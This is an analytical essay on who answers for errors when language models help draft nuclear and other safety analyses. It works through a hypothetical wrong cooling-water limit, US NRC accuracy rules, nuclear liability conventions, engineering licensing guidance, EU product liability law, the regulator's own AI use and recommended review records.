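Some officials envision a much smaller role for people. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna by Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors. One of his slides put human intervention at future AI-controlled plants at less than 5 per cent "during normal operations".

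That figure concerns running a plant, but Bahran said something similar about analysis. He described software that AI would use, "with minimal human intervention", to explore designs and rigorously analyse how they could fail, and added, "But of course, with humans in the loop."

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told 404 Media that the slides showed a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop, and called this unheard of for safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents and that people could lose the knowledge and safety culture they need to act.

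The percentage is less informative than it sounds, partly because 404 Media does not report whether it refers to time, actions or decisions. A low figure isn't alarming in itself, since the waterworks' controller already adjusts the chlorine pump all day without help. If an operator intervenes in ten adjustments out of 1,000, the human share is 1 per cent, but those ten may include the ones made on the day the analyser reads low. Normal operation also excludes the conditions in which people matter most.

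In safety analysis, who chooses the 5 per cent matters a great deal. Suppose people review only 50 rows of a 1,000-row worksheet, and the model selects the rows it rates as doubtful. The row that relies on the high-chlorine alarm probably won't be among them, because it looks doubtful only to somebody who knows about the shared analyser. A random sample of 50 would have only a 5 per cent chance of including that row. An expert choosing the rows could include every safeguard against a deadly hazard, but only if she knew the plant well enough to recognise them.

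Guerra's worry about lost knowledge applies to that expert, who would get very little practice from 50 rows a year. Bahran's "humans in the loop" would still be there, but they might not know which rows to ask for.

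## Who is accountable for the conclusions

Some errors will get past reviewers however a company chooses the rows they check, and somebody has to answer for those errors. The law mostly settled who that is before language models existed, because safety engineers have long relied on contractors' reports and calculation software. Answering for an error can mean losing a licence to practise, stopping a plant or compensating injured people, and different people bear these consequences.

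### A wrong temperature limit

A hypothetical American nuclear plant cools its emergency equipment with lake water. Its licence requires it to shut down when the lake is warmer than 33°C. Summers are getting hotter, so the company wants the NRC to raise this limit. According to the manufacturer's data sheet, the main heat exchanger removes enough heat after an accident only if the lake water entering it is no warmer than 35°C, although its casing and seals can withstand lake water of up to 38°C.

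An analyst asks a language model to draft this part of the application. The model writes "The heat exchanger can operate with cooling water up to 38°C", cites the right page and proposes 38°C as the new limit. The sentence is true of the casing, so the mistake is hard to spot. It resembles Gordian's confusion of safety limits with operating ranges.

The analyst leaves the figure in. An independent checker opens the data sheet, finds 38°C and initials the page. A licensed engineer reads the finished section and signs it, a senior manager approves the application, and the NRC grants the change. The next summer the lake reaches 37°C and the plant keeps running. Suppose the hot water would enter the heat exchanger at 60°C after an accident. The heat removed is roughly proportional to the difference between the two water temperatures, so the heat exchanger could remove only

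(60 − 37) / (60 − 35) = 0.92

of the heat it has to. No accident happens, and nobody notices until an engineer working on something else reads the data sheet that winter.

| Who | Their part in the error | Whom they answer to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool supplier | Sold a tool that confused two limits | The company, as far as the contract allows |
| Analyst | Did not ask what the 38°C applied to | Employer |
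| Independent checker | Confirmed the number but not its meaning | Employer |
| Signing engineer | Signed work she had not directed | State licensing board, and employer |
| Dutyholder | Submitted the wrong limit and ran the plant by it | NRC, and anybody harmed |
| Regulator | Approved the limit | Congress, the courts and the public |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds the company responsible for an honest mistake, so the analyst and the checker will probably face nothing worse than an uncomfortable meeting and some retraining. The commission can act against individuals, including a contractor's staff, only for deliberate misconduct, such as submitting a figure they know to be wrong.

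### Why the duty stays with the dutyholder

The British regulator ONR (2024) says in its policy on AI that dutyholders may pass some governance tasks to their suppliers, but "legal accountability remains with the dutyholder". ONR also assesses governance in the supply chain and takes action against the dutyholder if it finds that governance inadequate.

The operator remains accountable mainly because only it can shut the plant down on a hot day, test the heat exchanger or ask for a lower limit. If it could hand over its duty by buying a report, the regulator would have to pursue a consultant or software firm that has no power to make the plant safer. The operator would also have a reason to buy the report from whoever asked the fewest questions.

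The operator's contract may let it recover some of its costs from a consultant who got the limit wrong, but the operator remains responsible to the NRC for that limit.

American law makes the operator answerable for the accuracy of its information. Under Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), all information that an applicant or licensee provides to the agency, or that the rules require it to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Section 52.6, reproduced in the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, applies the same standard to holders of the newer types of reactor licence.

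"Material" roughly means capable of influencing the NRC's decision, and a shutdown temperature clearly is. The rule makes no exception for honest mistakes or for software, though intent affects how severely the NRC responds. For a model-written draft, the requirement to be "complete" matters as much as the requirement to be "accurate". If the application had correctly described 38°C as the casing's limit but left out the 35°C figure, every sentence would have been true, but the company would probably still have broken the rule.

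Section 50.9 also requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another reporting rule already covers it. If the engineer recognises the problem on a Thursday, the company has until Monday. The company violates this requirement only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so the two days do not start when the model writes 38°C.

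Drafting tools make that condition harder to apply. Suppose the tool had flagged a conflict between 35°C and 38°C, and nobody had read the flag. The regulation does not settle whether the company had "identified" anything. A cautious company would make a named person responsible for reading the flags, to avoid arguing the point after an accident.

### Nuclear liability

If the heat exchanger failed in an accident and radiation harmed people nearby, special liability rules would apply. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator is liable without proof of fault, and normally nobody else is, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Injured people don't have to find out whether the cause was a valve, a consultant or a language model. The operator must carry insurance, and many countries cap its liability. It can generally recover money only from a supplier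 whose written contract allows this or from an individual who intended to cause the damage.

The United States belongs to neither convention. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches a similar result through insurance. People can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and a fund financed by all reactor operators pay on behalf of whoever is liable.

An AI supplier would therefore be unlikely to pay for public damage from a nuclear accident that its tool helped cause. That makes compensation simpler but weakens the supplier's financial incentive to prevent such errors, so the operator has to create that incentive through the contract. Chemical works, railways and waterworks have no general equivalent of this channelling of liability, and people they harm may be able to sue several companies at once.

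### Responsible charge

In the United States, state law requires a licensed professional engineer to sign and seal many engineering documents. Many states exempt engineers who work in-house for a manufacturer or utility, so not every safety analysis carries a seal. An engineer who seals an analysis must have been in "responsible charge" of the work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Under this definition, someone who only reviews a document after others have prepared it is not in responsible charge.

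NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a hypothetical case. Engineer A can no longer rely on her retired mentor to review her drafts. She uses one AI tool to write a report on groundwater contamination and another, which she has never used before, to draw up plans for changes to the site. She checks the report thoroughly against professional journals but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

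The board found her use of AI for the report partly ethical. She knew the subject and had checked the text, but she had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. Sealing the plans after so little checking was unethical because she had not kept responsible charge, though using AI for them was not unethical in itself.

The board compared an AI tool to an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the result, and accepts it only once she understands it. This is why the report counted as engineering work even though a model wrote the first draft. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year, chosen the inputs and refined the prompts, so her involvement began long before she reviewed the text.

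The engineer who signed the section on the heat exchanger saw it only when it was finished. By NSPE's definition, she was not in responsible charge, and would not have been even if she had caught the error. If she had first written down that the limit was meant to be the highest lake water temperature that still gives enough cooling, it would have been much easier to recognise 38°C as the wrong number.

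The opinion is less consistent on disclosure. The board argues in its discussion that AI fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure, but it concludes that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only encourages them to consider doing so. That conclusion is a poor precedent for safety cases, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a language model wrote a paragraph won't look for the mistakes that such models tend to make.

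NSPE's opinions are advisory, but state boards can suspend or revoke a licence. North Carolina's board is considerably stricter in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The board says engineers should give a model only data they have verified as accurate and complete, and should not use AI to take on projects outside their established competence. They must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

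This presumably means reaching the same conclusion by their own methods, since nobody could reproduce a model's exact wording. For the heat exchanger, that takes a data sheet and a short calculation. Few people could do it for a whole safety case, because they would have to reproduce the earthquake analysis, the chemistry and the human error probabilities. It is more practical for several engineers to sign, each for the part she could have done herself.

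*Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), published by the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade association, is less strict. It suggests that firms "will likely want" human editing of AI output, for example an "independent review by the person in responsible charge". For safety work, the reviewer should be someone else, because the person in responsible charge directed the work and cannot check it independently. Appendix B requires an independent checker for nuclear design.

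### A consultancy that had to repay part of its fee

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent academic works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. A university researcher noticed the nonexistent works after the government published the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the work had involved a GPT-4o model. The government department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood.

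The consultancy bore the consequences because it had put its name on the report, but they were modest. The report concerned public administration, so no engineer's licence was at stake. Readers did not learn that a model had been involved until after the errors came to light.

Invented references are among the easier errors for an outsider to find, because anyone can search for a book and fail to find it. The 38°C figure has a real source, so a suspicious reader who looked it up would be reassured. Operators should not count on the public to find that kind of mistake.

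### What the tool supplier owes

Standard software contracts typically disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap damages at a sum related to the fees. Suppose the nuclear plant pays $200,000 a year for its drafting tool, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and correcting the limit forces a ten-day shutdown that costs $1 million a day. Even if the operator proves the supplier was at fault, it recovers at most 2 per cent of its loss.

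A large buyer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but it should probably put more effort into other terms, such as advance notice of model changes, continued access to old versions, and a duty to hand over logs and help investigate errors. These terms help the operator find every other document with the same fault, which is worth more to it than a refund.

People outside the contract have stronger rights in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, and explicitly counts software as a product. Its recitals extend this to cloud services and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024, the text adopted by the legislators).

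The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states had to write them into national law by 9 December, and a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has done so. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known public progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reported that Germany published its act on 27 October.

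The directive helps less with errors in a safety analysis than its broad definition of a product suggests. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. The directive covers neither damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes nor purely financial losses, such as those from the plant's ten-day shutdown. It also excludes nuclear accidents where an international convention already covers the liability.

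Suppose a German waterworks relies on a model-written hazard analysis that omits the risk of chlorine siphoning from its tank into the water, and the water injures a customer. Her claim against the AI supplier would be difficult because, under the recitals of the EU Product Liability Directive, software is a product but information is not. The supplier could argue that its program ran normally and that the harm came from information that engineers chose to believe. She could reply that a program sold for finding hazards is defective if it misses an obvious one. The directive does not specify how to treat text that a model generates, so courts will have to decide.

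The supplier's contract with the waterworks could not limit her claim, and the supplier could not reduce what it owed her by showing that the waterworks' checker was careless too. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused her harm, the court would have to presume either one once she had shown it was likely.

However, she would hardly need any of this, because water is also a product under the directive. Over-chlorinated drinking water is plainly defective, so she could claim against the waterworks without mentioning the model. The waterworks could then try to recover the money from the AI supplier, but only if the supplier was liable for the same injury. In practice, the dutyholder would probably pay first here too, and then have to argue with its supplier.

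According to A&O Shearman, the German act also lets courts order third parties to a lawsuit, including software providers, to disclose evidence, subject to protections for trade secrets. A supplier's logs could therefore be used as evidence in a case against one of its customers.

Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life, though most drafting tools probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back separate liability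 rules for AI.

Britain has not changed its law yet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### When the regulator uses models too

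The operator remains accountable after the NRC approves the new limit, but that approval is the last planned check before the plant runs by it. That check now partly involves language models. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists two tools in use: SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight, and Microsoft's Copilot. The agency was preparing to test others from OpenAI and Google. Its strategic plan of September 2025 also includes applications to increase reactor power and renew licences among the documents that generative AI could help review.

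*Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, credits AI tools with faster reviews. The agency's own account of its licensing work gives a more specific figure, which is harder to attribute to AI. The NRC cuts its estimates of review time and cost by at least 15 per cent, so a review that it would have scheduled for 20 months now gets 17 at most. The agency mentions this reduction together with other changes, such as drafting its safety evaluation earlier. It also sets the figure before the review begins, so the figure doesn't measure how much time a model saved.

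A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory would change the process much more. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95 per cent of exchanges between applicant and NRC raised no issue that blocked the review. He suggests that AI agents on both sides could settle such exchanges, and estimates that this would cut time by 65 per cent and labour by up to 77 per cent.

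Somebody has to decide in advance which exchanges don't matter, and that is difficult. If an NRC reviewer asks "What is the source for 38°C?", the request looks routine. An agent would answer correctly, with the page number, and close the question, but a human engineer who had to look up the answer might notice the 35°C on the same page.

The NRC says people stay in charge. Its inventory states that AI "is not used as a substitute for professional judgment". Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March that "we're always validating, always looking at the outputs" (FedScoop). In September the chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said staff need to know how to validate and challenge a result and "when human judgment must prevail" (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). These are sensible principles, but the officials gave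 no figures for how many errors staff catch.

Checking also takes experienced people, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that 510 employees left in the 16 months to May 2026, while the agency hired 59. These losses give the agency a good reason to use models, but they also leave it with fewer people who can tell when a model is wrong.

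The applicant and the regulator could easily rely on the same model, which creates a further risk. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), and so did the Microsoft tool that Idaho's researchers used to draft a safety analysis. Even if the models are different versions, they are likely to share many tendencies. If a reviewer uses SimplifAI to check whether the data sheet supports 38°C, it may interpret the sentence about the casing exactly as the applicant's model did. The file would then show checks by two organisations, but the second would add almost no assurance.

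Applicants may also adapt to the regulator's tools. The commentary *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* points to the Energy Department's plan for a "reviewing agent" that will evaluate AI-generated documents against NRC guidance before they are submitted. Such an agent should save everyone time by catching missing sections. But if it closely resembles the NRC's own tool, an applicant can revise a document until it passes, and the NRC's tool will then miss any errors that remain.

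AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* proposes the simplest solution. A ban would remove the shared model, but it would also prevent people from using models to find gaps and contradictions in applications, one of the better-supported uses. It would be hard to enforce too, because general assistants are now part of ordinary office software.

The NRC could protect its independence with less drastic measures. It could ask applicants which model they used and avoid that model for the same application. More usefully, its reviewers could start from different information. A reviewer who calculates the highest safe water temperature from the heat exchanger's test results before opening the application will arrive at 35°C, whichever model the agency has bought. Reviewers could also assess a sample of sections in each application without any model, so that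 the agency learns what its tools miss. According to Nuclear News, the Energy Department wants a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing. That group could agree on what applicants have to disclose.

### Records that show who decided what

When the engineer finds the error that winter, the operator has to find out how the 38°C limit got into the licence and where else the same mistake may be. It can do neither if its file contains only a finished section and a signature. The table shows what the file should have contained if the review had caught the error and somebody had corrected the limit.

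| Record | Example for the temperature limit | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | "A language model drafted this section and proposed the limit" | Shows reviewers and the regulator where to look harder |
| Version | Model, date, instructions and search settings | Finds other documents from the same set-up |
| Sources | Data sheet, revision C, page 12 | Shows what the model had in front of it |
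| Changes | "38°C changed to 35°C by the analyst, 4 March" | Shows who chose the final figure |
| Reasons | "38°C is the casing's limit. Tests show enough cooling only up to 35°C" | Shows that the reviewer understood the figure |
| Signature | Author, checker and responsible engineer, each for a stated scope | Shows who answers for what |

Software can keep the first four with almost no effort. In the Idaho drafting system described by Mandelli and colleagues, each passage also carries a content hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters the passage. The system keeps one version of the draft with all its citations for auditors and a clean one for readers. It can also produce a log of the second model's verdicts on doubtful sentences for the applicant to submit with the safety report.

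The developers call that second model an "independent judge" and suggest that the log would demonstrate independent review. The log is well worth submitting, but the label is too strong, because both models use the same passages and nobody can hold a model accountable if it is wrong.

Disclosure of AI use should be specific. *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026), an Idaho report on licence amendments, acknowledges that its authors used the laboratory's AiVA assistant and Microsoft Copilot to improve the wording. That is about the right amount of detail for help with wording, but it would be far too little for a safety limit, because a reader needs to know whether a model chose the number or only edited the sentence containing it.

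The reasons and the signature take a person's time, and they are the easiest records to fake. An engineer can write "Reviewed, no comments" without having read anything. A statement such as "I confirmed from the test report that 35°C is the highest inlet temperature with enough cooling" is much harder to sign without doing the work. It also limits what the engineer answers for, which is fair to her. A single signature for a 208-page document makes one person responsible for a thousand statements and doesn't show which of them she checked.

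The company should keep these records while anyone relies on the analysis, and for some years afterwards. According to Legal 500, claims under the EU directive can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Good records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If the log shows that the checker approved the page in four minutes, she looks careless. The file should therefore also record how many pages the manager assigned to her and the deadline. If she had 200 pages to check in two days, she had only about four minutes for each, and the manager who set that deadline should also answer for the result.
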